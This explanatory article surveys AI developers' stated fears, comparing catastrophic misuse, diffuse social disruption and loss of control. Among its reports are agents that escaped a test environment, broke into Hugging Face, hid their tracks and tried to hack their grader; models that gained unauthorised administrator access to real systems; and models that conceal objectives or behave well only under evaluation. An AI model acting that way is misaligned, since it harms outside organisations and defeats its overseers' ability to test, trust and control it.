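# Catastrophic misuse and diffuse social disruption in AI developers' stated fears

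## Two kinds of worst case

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their leaders often warn about what their own products could do. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI did so within days of each other in September 2026, in statements calling for slower development. Such warnings describe two kinds of disaster. In one, somebody uses AI to kill a great many people or cripple systems a country depends on. In the other, ordinary use of AI gradually erodes jobs, public debate, personal relationships and people's control over their own institutions.

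These fears matter in practice because the same companies decide which dangers to test for and when to release a model. A few governments have begun to require parts of this process by law, but most of it was still voluntary at the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. A developer sets out its choices in a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

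In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

### A pathogen and a hiring freeze

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass death or very large damage, chiefly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. The standard example is a novice with a pathogen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry as a model guiding an amateur through acquiring and then deploying a dangerous biological agent.

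Much of what the amateur lacks is practical skill that people usually learn only in a laboratory. Models have become good at supplying some of it. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. It is less clear whether such help would enable an amateur to make a weapon. Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools available without it. They mostly use harmless stand-in tasks because experiments with actual weapons could breach weapons treaties. Early studies found small effects or none, but a later one found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. The amateur would still need materials and equipment, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people this requirement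 stops.

Diffuse disruption is large harm that builds up from many ordinary uses of AI, with no single attack, culprit or moment. For example, a translation agency finds that a model can write the drafts its juniors used to write, so it leaves two junior posts empty. Its competitors do the same a year later. Nobody gets fired, and no manager has done anything unreasonable. But young people can't enter the trade, and after a decade or two it also runs short of experienced translators, because too few beginners were hired and trained.

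Something like the first half of that story may be under way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies that found falling employment since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. Overall employment showed no effect. Newer Bank of Korea figures, reported in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), show that the number of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 in work fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, while employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring, so the figures are consistent with the story but don't establish it.

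### Misuse, accident and structure

The split between the two kinds of disaster is older than today's models. By 2019, people commonly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically or maliciously, and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this left out a great deal. Both categories cover only the last step before the harm, such as a criminal using a tool or software failing. Technology can also do harm earlier, by changing the situation in which sensible people make decisions, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural risk.

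Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to cause it. Mobilisation timetables were so interdependent that a government had to move its whole army quickly or not at all, which pushed even defensive states towards war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But if this reading is right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe even though nobody misused it and it worked as designed.

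They propose asking whether the danger would have been lower if the person closest to the harm had behaved differently. With misuse or an accident, it would have dropped a good deal, but with a structural risk it would have stayed about the same, because someone else in that position would have faced the same pressures. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope grew so steep than which event set off the slide.

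An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its rivals, while they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineers might have helped, but different incentives would have too.

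The diffuse category comes from the structural harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed in 2019, which include labour displacement, monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy. Diffuse disruption is the part of structural risk in which the harm itself is gradual. Structural risk also covers the possibility that AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, so that a state feels it must strike first in a crisis. The cause in that case is slow and impersonal, but the harm would occur within hours.

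Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, and the idea reappears in a 2025 paper he co-wrote with Shah and colleagues. The paper has four risk areas. It keeps misuse and divides accident into misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes harm unknowingly. The fourth area is structural risk, and its examples are diffuse fears: AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, information nobody knows whether to trust, work that no longer gives a sense of achievement, and growing inequality. The paper sets structural risks aside because each tends to need its own remedy, often involving new norms or institutions that a developer is poorly placed to supply. That is a fair description of the difficulty, but it also means that a leading developer's technical plan for preventing severe harm concentrates on misuse and misalignment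 and helps only indirectly with the other two areas.

One objection to the scheme concerns blame. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* on the forum LessWrong, Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, said that "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter pointed to negligence, which fits neither misuse nor accident very well. Calling a harm diffuse describes how it builds up but doesn't settle who should have acted. A company that foresees a slow harm and releases its product anyway has not attacked anyone, but blaming only the incentives would be generous to the company.

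### Four questions

Four questions distinguish the two kinds of harm more usefully than their labels do, because the answers help show what a developer or a government can do about each.

| | Catastrophic misuse | Diffuse disruption |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the harm arrive? | Hours to months after a datable act | Over years |
| Can anyone trace it to one actor or model? | Usually to an attacker, sometimes to a model | Rarely to either |
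| Can a developer test for it before release? | Partly, by testing what the model can do | Hardly, since it depends on how people adopt the model |
| Who could prevent it? | Developers, with help from governments and suppliers of dangerous materials | Employers, schools, legislatures and many others, with no developer able to do it alone |

A slow harm leaves time to respond. Shah and colleagues include this in their definition of a structural risk, whose cause stretches over so long a period that people could "in principle" counteract it. The World Internet Conference recommends testing before release when harm could come quickly and prove hard to reverse, and monitoring and early adjustment when harm accumulates and there is a long time to act. But people may not agree that anything is wrong until the change is well advanced, or may see it and fail to coordinate. Waiting for better evidence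 is reasonable only if someone is collecting that evidence and is ready to act on it.

Harm is harder to trace than the table suggests, even for misuse. An attacker may use a model that anyone can download and run privately, which leaves the developer with no record. But misuse still involves a crime and someone who committed it. In the Korean case, even with four years of administrative records, the bank could not determine how much of the decline AI in general had caused, let alone one company's model.

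Before releasing a model, developers test it for catastrophic misuse by giving it tasks that resemble steps towards a weapon or a cyberattack. If the model fails after a serious attempt to draw out its abilities, the developer has some grounds for thinking it safe in that respect. If it succeeds, the developer must judge what attackers would do with that ability and whether its safeguards would hold. Diffuse harm often cannot be tested for in a comparable way, because the same model could eliminate the junior jobs in one profession and enlarge another, depending on what employers decide. Researchers can sometimes measure part of such harm. The World Internet Conference describes a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in which an AI tutor that could hand over answers improved practice scores. Once the researchers took it away, those students scored about 17% lower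 in examinations than students who had never had it. Such a trial can detect one slow harm in one setting, but it provides much less evidence about how ten years of such tutors would affect a school system.

To prevent catastrophic misuse, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and limit access to vetted customers. Each of these measures can fail, but they directly hinder an attacker from using the capability. The equivalent for the translation agency would be a model that refuses to translate. The developer's customers would switch to a rival's model, so the junior posts would still go unfilled.

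### Loss of control

A third fear, loss of control, fits neither category. It means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. The imagined harm is at least as large as that of catastrophic misuse, up to human extinction, but it does not require a human attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

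The report concluded, from evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the open internet. ABC News reported that about 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into another AI firm, Hugging Face, and tried to cover their tracks while working to complete the test. The testers had deliberately removed safeguards, and the incident was far from a takeover, but it showed a large group of agents doing serious things that nobody had asked for. Sauvik Das, a cybersecurity researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, still told ABC News that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood warrants.

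On the four questions, a sudden loss of control mostly resembles misuse. Investigators could probably trace it to a particular model, and the developer is the obvious party to prevent it. But it is harder to test for. Developers can usually test for pathogen risks without the model working against them, whereas models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and one that behaves well only during tests would pass a test for loss of control.

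People can also lose control gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive path, where one abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation, from an accumulative one, where many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock brings it down. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that no such shock is needed. Economies and states serve people tolerably well, they argue, partly because they depend on people's work, and this incentive weakens as machines replace that work. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, which makes it hard to fit within the definition of loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that, because there is no single agent or event to guard against, much of the work has to happen downstream, in how society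 absorbs AI and whether people's needs are still met.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power, which is a strong assumption about a society in that much trouble. Even so, the same phrase now covers two different problems. Shah and colleagues classify the active version as misalignment, which they work on, and the gradual version as a structural risk, which they leave to others.

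The categories can also contribute to one another. In July 2026 an OpenAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay that sorts bad futures into families, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control and a "hot mess", in which things go very badly without any single event or cause. The researcher guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess. In the essay's example, misuse is one step in a longer chain: job losses sour public opinion, a terrorist group uses AI to help carry out a serious but not catastrophic attack, a frightened government restricts access to new models, and secret development by rival powers creates a temptation to strike first.

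### Fraud, the awkward case

Mass fraud with AI shows how much the distinction between misuse and disruption is a matter of degree. It is plainly misuse by intent. Criminals clone a voice and call a parent, or pose as a chief executive and ask for a transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Documented losses range from millions of dollars that executives sent to impostors to small sums from people who thought a relative was in trouble.

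Judged by the four questions, however, voice-cloning fraud has features of both kinds of worst case. One theft takes minutes, but total losses grow over years. Each call has a culprit, but victims are often too embarrassed to report it, and investigators struggle to trace synthetic content to whoever made it. A developer can check before release whether a model will imitate a voice, but the result is little help in predicting how much fraud will follow, since the same ability is used to read books aloud and to give a voice to people who have lost their own. Prevention falls partly to developers but also to banks, telephone companies, the police and families who agree on a password. The fraud also makes people stop trusting phone calls, a harm that no criminal intends.

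The World Internet Conference classifies fraud as misuse and treats catastrophe as a separate category. For harm that is urgent but fairly contained in each instance, it recommends a quick response through reporting, warnings and help for victims. That seems right for any one case, but not necessarily for the combined harm. OpenAI's safety framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as severe harm. A single scam call would fall far below that threshold, but 200 million thefts of $1,000 each would total $200 billion.

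## What company leaders say they fear

On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement and kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign.

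The short statement leaves out how extinction would come about. One signatory could have had a terrorist's pathogen in mind and another a system that nobody can switch off. But both comparisons are with disasters that kill on a huge scale, and the sentence does not mention work, dependence on machines or public debate. Those fears appear in testimony, interviews and essays, and since October 2026 in a stock market filing.

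### Altman's changing answer

Two weeks before the statement, on 16 May 2023, Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded to the point about jobs, saying that some would disappear but that he expected better ones to replace them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic who was also testifying, said that Altman's worst fear was probably not unemployment and pointed out that he had still not named it.

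Altman said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He was more specific about elections, worrying that models could persuade and mislead voters individually. His main proposal was a government agency to license the most capable models.

He did express a preference in February 2024, when he spoke by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. He said he was not much interested in killer robots in the streets and was more concerned about "very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI systems spread through society and things go badly wrong without anyone intending harm. That comes close to a definition of diffuse disruption. But the remedy he favoured was an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors could check a dangerous model in a data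 centre, but it is hard to see what they would inspect to find a subtle misalignment.

On 22 July 2025 Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital rules. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, reports that he described three categories of risk, in this order:

1. Bad actors exploit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
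2. Developers lose control of a system, as in science fiction.
3. Society comes to depend so heavily on AI that human oversight and decision-making decay, including in government.

Altman added that emotional overreliance on AI was already becoming a concern, especially among the young.

Altman's list of risks includes one slow harm, dependence on AI, but not job loss. He discussed job loss separately and fairly calmly, predicting that "entire classes of jobs" would disappear and that new ones would arrive, as in most of history.

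He gave the audience practical advice on a fourth subject, fraud. He said banks should stop relying on a customer's voice or face alone, because AI had defeated most ways of checking identity other than passwords. Lichtenberg records no comparable advice for any of the three categories. This gap matters most for dependence, because developers already had safety testing and alignment research for the first two categories, however imperfect, but no established programme for keeping a government able to overrule an adviser that is usually right.

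### Attackers or entry-level jobs

On 28 May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He said companies and politicians were "sugar-coating" this, and he suggested taxing AI companies' revenue to help the people affected.

In a CNN interview about a week later, Hassabis said he worried less about job loss than about bad actors getting hold of powerful systems and about keeping those systems under control as they became more autonomous. He expected AI to change a great deal of work but thought that new and better jobs usually follow such changes. He said society would need to find a way to share the extra productivity. He also wanted international agreement on how AI may be used, but admitted that geopolitics made this difficult.

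Hassabis and Amodei do differ, but the contrast is easy to overstate. Hassabis explicitly ranked attackers and loss of control above job losses as concerns. Amodei complained that other leaders were avoiding the subject of unemployment, but he did not claim that it was worse than a pandemic.

Hassabis said more about work in 2026. Speaking alongside Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said he expected AI to begin affecting junior jobs and internships during the year. He saw sharing the gains fairly as a serious problem, and thought that people's need for meaning and purpose might be a bigger one.

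Two prominent figures rejected both kinds of fear. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips used to train AI, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, both about AI being too frightening for others to build and about it eliminating everyone's jobs. In Paris two years earlier, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous" and said he did not expect AI to put large numbers of people out of work permanently. He argued that people who fear a takeover wrongly project human drives, such as the wish to dominate, onto machines. This argument challenges one account of loss of control but does little to address the worry about a human attacker.

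Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, is harder to classify. He signed the 2023 statement, and his book of the same year, *The Coming Wave*, is about the spread of dangerous technologies, including engineered pathogens. In August 2025 he published an essay about a much slower danger, arguing that companies would soon be able to build AI that seems conscious, and that many people would believe in its consciousness strongly enough to campaign for its rights. He has also predicted that AI will be able to automate most white-collar work within 18 months (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions*). That is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, and whether it amounts to a fear depends on how employers use that ability.

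### Amodei's five risks and a softer line on jobs

The fullest inventory by any of these leaders is Amodei's essay of 26 January 2026. The Irish Times (2026) put it at nearly 20,000 words and quoted his view that humanity "needs to wake up". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, sets out to map the risks while avoiding what he calls doomerism, by which he means treating disaster as inevitable and also thinking about AI in a quasi-religious way. He describes five risks:

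- AI systems act against human intentions.
- Individuals or small groups use AI to cause mass destruction. Biology worries him most here, because an attack could kill so many people and is so difficult to defend against.
- Governments or companies use AI to seize power or hold on to it. He includes AI companies among the possible culprits and concedes that this is awkward for the head of one to write.
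- The economy changes so fast that many people lose their work while wealth collects in a few hands.
- Rapid change has indirect effects that nobody planned, including unhealthy attachment to AI and a loss of human purpose.

The first two risks correspond to loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and the last two are diffuse disruption. The third could be either, because it could take the form of a coup, which has a date and a culprit, or a gradual build-up of surveillance, which may have neither. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei sees potential for such abuse within democracies too, and supports civil liberties legislation to counter it. He also repeated his prediction about entry-level jobs, again giving a range of one to five years.

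In February 2026 Altman still expected job losses to grow and the effect of AI doing jobs to "begin to be palpable" over the next few years (Fortune, 2026). In late May he told Matt Comyn, chief executive of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, in an interview that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and was "delighted" about it, because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then. Also in May, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Rogelberg presented the two remarks as a joint retreat from predictions of a jobs apocalypse, just as both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

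Neither Altman nor Amodei retreated as far as that suggests. When Altman gave his warning a year earlier, he also said he believed people never run out of new things to do, and in May 2026 he added that the risk "still may" materialise. Amodei's original claim was about entry-level jobs, but Rogelberg describes it as half of all white-collar jobs, which makes Amodei's change of position look greater. Amodei's newer argument also depends on AI being unable to do 10% of the work. If a model later learns to do that part too, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect the worker to keep the job.

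Not everyone at Anthropic softened their warnings. In the same week as Altman's interview, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) treated Olah and Altman as representatives of opposing camps, but Amodei's remark about the remaining 10% suggests that opinion did not divide neatly by company.

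### The reasons given for slowing down

In September 2026, a fear about AI led Amodei to call for slower progress at his own company and its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) first lists the familiar dangers of loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Amodei then gives the two reasons he decided to call for a slowdown, both mainly about control.

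His first reason is that AI now does much of the work of building the next AI. He writes that this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand the systems they are making. His second reason is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He describes the agents as a devoted collective that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its work. He says a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over "the entire internet" within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

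Amodei's two reasons for slowing the technology include neither job loss nor bioterrorism, though he named both as serious dangers in the same essay. He could therefore regard a danger as serious without treating it as a reason to slow down. In making his case, he comes nearest to the diffuse fears when he remarks that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation.

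Altman posted his agreement the same day, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) places the posts in a week when an Anthropic employee had publicly resigned with a warning of possible doom and outrage was spreading among the public and in Congress. Altman committed to "pace the frontier" and to give outside evaluators access to his company. He and Musk were endorsing someone else's argument in a line or two, so the posts are weak evidence of how either man would rank the dangers himself.

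On stage in London in November 2023, Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that he thought AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary, leaving people to work only for personal satisfaction. He expected abundance to follow and thought the difficulty would be finding meaning in life. He treated mass job displacement more as a condition to get used to than a disaster to prevent, though he has repeatedly described AI itself as a threat to human survival.

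### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, provides a check on what the company's leaders had said elsewhere. A US company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, before it first sells shares to the public, and buyers can sue if the document misstates or omits something material. Executives can exaggerate or leave something out in an interview with little legal risk.

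Lawyers write the risk factors section of a securities filing largely to protect the company, since an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to sue over the event. This encourages the company to list every danger anyone can think of, so a harm's appearance in the filing is weak evidence that the leaders fear it. The company's admissions of what has already happened and the wording of its warnings are stronger evidence.

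The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them, compared with 38 for SpaceX. The length does not reflect fear of AI alone, because many of the risk factors concern ordinary business matters such as keeping staff, securing computing power and depending on a few large customers.

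Anthropic tells investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company expects future models to have such abilities too, and concedes that people have already got round its safeguards and may do so again. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) quotes a passage on malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and the statement that follows it, that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm". Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe might cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

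Loss of control gets at least as much detail. Anthropic writes that autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, because of misalignment or self-preserving behaviour. Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and their alignment may become harder to measure. According to Mills, Anthropic has also disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

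The filing covers diffuse harms less evenly. Anthropic tells investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, in ways that erode trust and destabilise the geopolitical order. It also raises misinformation and authoritarian governments' use of AI for surveillance. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, adds job displacement to the list. But he found only one passing mention of overreliance on AI, and none of deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising. Dependence on AI, one of Altman's three categories of risk, is therefore nearly absent from Anthropic's list.

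Chakravorti objects that Anthropic treats even the harms it does list as risks to Anthropic. The form requires this. A worker who loses a job to AI matters to an investor only if the loss leads to a lawsuit, a new law or a public backlash. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover the harms to everyone else. The idea has some legal basis because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects.

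The filing is also more guarded than Amodei is under his own name. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing's best-known passage instead begins by reporting that concerns "have been raised" inside and outside the company, and goes on to mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down considerably. Mills calls the same risk factors the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Both judgements are fair, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild by Anthropic's standards.

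A larger discrepancy concerns AI that builds AI. In September Amodei wrote publicly that developers must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". Six weeks later, in October, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic presented this work as the core of its business plan and told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to go ahead only alongside everyone else and under shared limits, though its messages to the public and to investors still differed in emphasis.

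Anthropic seems aware of the difficulty. Chakravorti found that the company's risk factors include a warning that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

### Events, audiences and speakers

The table lists the main statements by date. A dash means that the speaker did not mention that kind of harm in the remarks reported from that occasion.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Catastrophic fear | Diffuse fear | Ranking |
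|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2023, US Senate | Unspecified "significant harm to the world" | Personalised disinformation, some job loss | None |
| Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Suleyman | May 2023, joint statement | Extinction, cause unspecified | — | On a level with pandemics and nuclear war |
| LeCun | June 2023, Paris | Rejects AI takeover | Rejects permanent mass unemployment | Neither |
| Musk | November 2023, London | AI as a threat to humanity | Loss of meaning once work is optional | Catastrophe first |
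| Altman | February 2024, Dubai | Killer robots, of little interest to him | Subtle societal misalignments | Diffuse first |
| Amodei | May 2025, Axios | — | Loss of half of entry-level office jobs | None, but calls jobs neglected |
| Hassabis | June 2025, CNN | Bad actors, loss of control | Job loss, unshared gains | Catastrophe first |
| Huang | June 2025, Paris | Rejects Amodei's view | Rejects Amodei's view | Neither |
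| Altman | July 2025, Federal Reserve | Bad actors, loss of control | Dependence on AI | Dependence listed third |
| Suleyman | August 2025, essay | — | AI that seems conscious | None |
| Amodei | January 2026, essay | Loss of control, mass destruction, seizure of power | Economic disruption, indirect effects | Five risks, with biology the worst form of misuse |
| Altman | May 2026, interview with Comyn | — | Job loss, smaller than he had expected | None |
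| Amodei | September 2026, essay | Loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism | Economic disruption | Loss of control is the reason to slow down |
| Altman, Musk | September 2026, posts | Endorse Amodei's call | — | None of their own |
| Anthropic | October 2026, S-1 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Power concentration, job displacement, misinformation | None, all treated as business risks |

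Amodei had feared loss of control for years, but he didn't ask his industry to slow down until September 2026. Events best explain the change. He cited the Hugging Face incident and a recent acceleration, and he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could have learned little about the danger from such weak models. The public alarm of that week may have affected the timing, but it can't explain the content of his argument, since anyone could check his reasons against the incident.

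Altman may also have changed his mind about jobs because the losses he expected did not arrive on time. This explanation is weaker, because researchers at the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since late 2022, which means the losses had been absent the whole time he was predicting them.

What company leaders say about diffuse social disruption seems to vary more with the audience than what they say about catastrophic misuse. Altman talked about fraud to bankers and about societies going subtly wrong to a summit of governments. Olah brought up labour at the Vatican. This is partly because hosts choose the questions. In 2023 Blumenthal raised jobs, and Altman might not have done so himself. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all included catastrophic misuse when they listed their main fears in 2025 and 2026, and so did Anthropic's lawyers.

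Events and audience don't explain all the differences in what leaders say they fear. Amodei and Hassabis stressed different dangers when they spoke to large news organisations about a week apart, with the same models on the market. Huang had seen the same technology and dismissed both men's concerns. These differences probably reflect what each person believes or what each company sells.

The upcoming share sales may also explain the gentler tone on jobs in May 2026, since an executive courting investors has a reason to avoid predicting mass unemployment. But Olah, a co-founder of a company that was also preparing to list, gave his warning that same week. The S-1 can't settle the question either, because the lawyers would have included job displacement regardless of what Amodei thought about it.

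## How each kind of harm is supposed to unfold

Company leaders usually name an outcome, such as a pandemic or mass unemployment, and leave out most of the steps that would lead to it. Researchers have tried to fill in those steps. They can use a formula familiar to insurers for catastrophic misuse, but for diffuse disruption they mostly have stories about incentives, which are harder to check.

### Attackers, attempts and odds

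People use the word "risk" in at least four ways, according to Kasirzadeh, and one of them is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its cost. In her example, a model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. An attack needs more terms, because somebody has to decide to carry it out:

*expected loss per year = people with intent × attempts per person per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage if it succeeds*

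If 20 people want to cause a pandemic and each tries once every 20 years, the world faces one attempt a year on average.

Uplift mainly raises an attack's chance of success, but it can also lead to more attempts, because someone who had dismissed the project as hopeless might try it if a model could teach them. A more skilled attacker might also do more damage. Fear of getting caught reduces the number of attempts. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model. The officer may as well ask if the model can only refuse, but asking could get him killed if the developer might notice and expose the plan.

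The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a model's test results to an attacker's chance of success. An attack usually requires several things to go right, and if they are independent, their probabilities multiply. Moderate help with every stage can therefore matter more than a very high score on one. Suppose an attack has four stages and an amateur has a 30% chance of getting through each, so the whole attempt has a 0.8% chance of success. A model that raises the chance at one stage to 90% lifts the total to only 2.4%, while a model that raises all four to 60% lifts it to 13%.

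Some stages of a biological attack are physical. Barak points out that the attacker has to obtain materials, make the weapon and distribute it without anyone noticing. Good advice makes these steps easier, but the attacker still has to carry them out. Still, he thinks biological weapons depend more on information than chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons do, because many people may already be able to get the materials and equipment. This is why so much of the worry about chatbots and weapons concerns biology.

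A cyberattack takes knowledge of software weaknesses and a lot of labour, but hardly any materials. AI can supply the knowledge and labour to both attackers and defenders. Barak attributes much of today's insecurity to two financial problems. Companies earn more from new features than from fixing bugs, whose cost often falls on someone else, and a hospital or city hall can't afford security staff around the clock. He expects cheap AI labour to ease both problems and so help defenders more than attackers in the end, though attackers may adopt it sooner. That is plausible for a large software company that can update its products automatically, but less convincing for a hospital, which would still have to trust an AI agent with its systems and interrupt its work to install the fixes.

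Nobody knows how many people have the intent. Cyberattacks are common, as Barak notes, while attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons are very rare. They may be rare because almost nobody wants to carry one out, in which case uplift changes little, or because a fair number of people have wanted to and couldn't, in which case it could change a great deal. The historical record fits both explanations, and a person's view of AI and bioweapons probably depends heavily on which one they believe.

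The formula also describes misuse by terrorists better than misuse by governments. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, lists stable worldwide totalitarianism among the possible results of AI misuse. A regime pursuing that has to succeed only once and can keep trying for decades, so counting its attempts per year makes little sense.

### Goals that are easy to measure

No comparable formula exists for diffuse harm. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), an influential early account by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would contribute to the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly tell whether the help succeeded.

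Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. Machine learning would strengthen this tendency because it can search a huge number of strategies for the one that scores best. A police force that wants fewer reported crimes could suppress complaints and hide its failures. At first people would notice and choose a better measure. As the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to find a better measure, and that AI would itself be pursuing a measurable target. People really would get richer for a while, so well-informed observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong.

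Christiano also describes a more abrupt failure. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because doing so gains it more influence. Tests for good behaviour may then select systems that are good at looking well behaved. These systems would make themselves useful until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, caused many of them to fail or stop cooperating at once. By then, people might depend on them too much to recover.

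He presents both endings as what happens if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. The early part of the story looks like diffuse disruption, but much of that disruption has a technical cause that developers could in principle remove.

One objection is that AI also improves human judgement. Bob could ask a capable model to explain Alice's record, and a company that maximises this quarter's sales at any cost may go bankrupt next year. But companies can measure long-run profit and survival too. Competition would eliminate companies that harm themselves, but it would do much less to stop those that prosper by harming others. The objection is therefore stronger for products whose users bear the damage and can leave.

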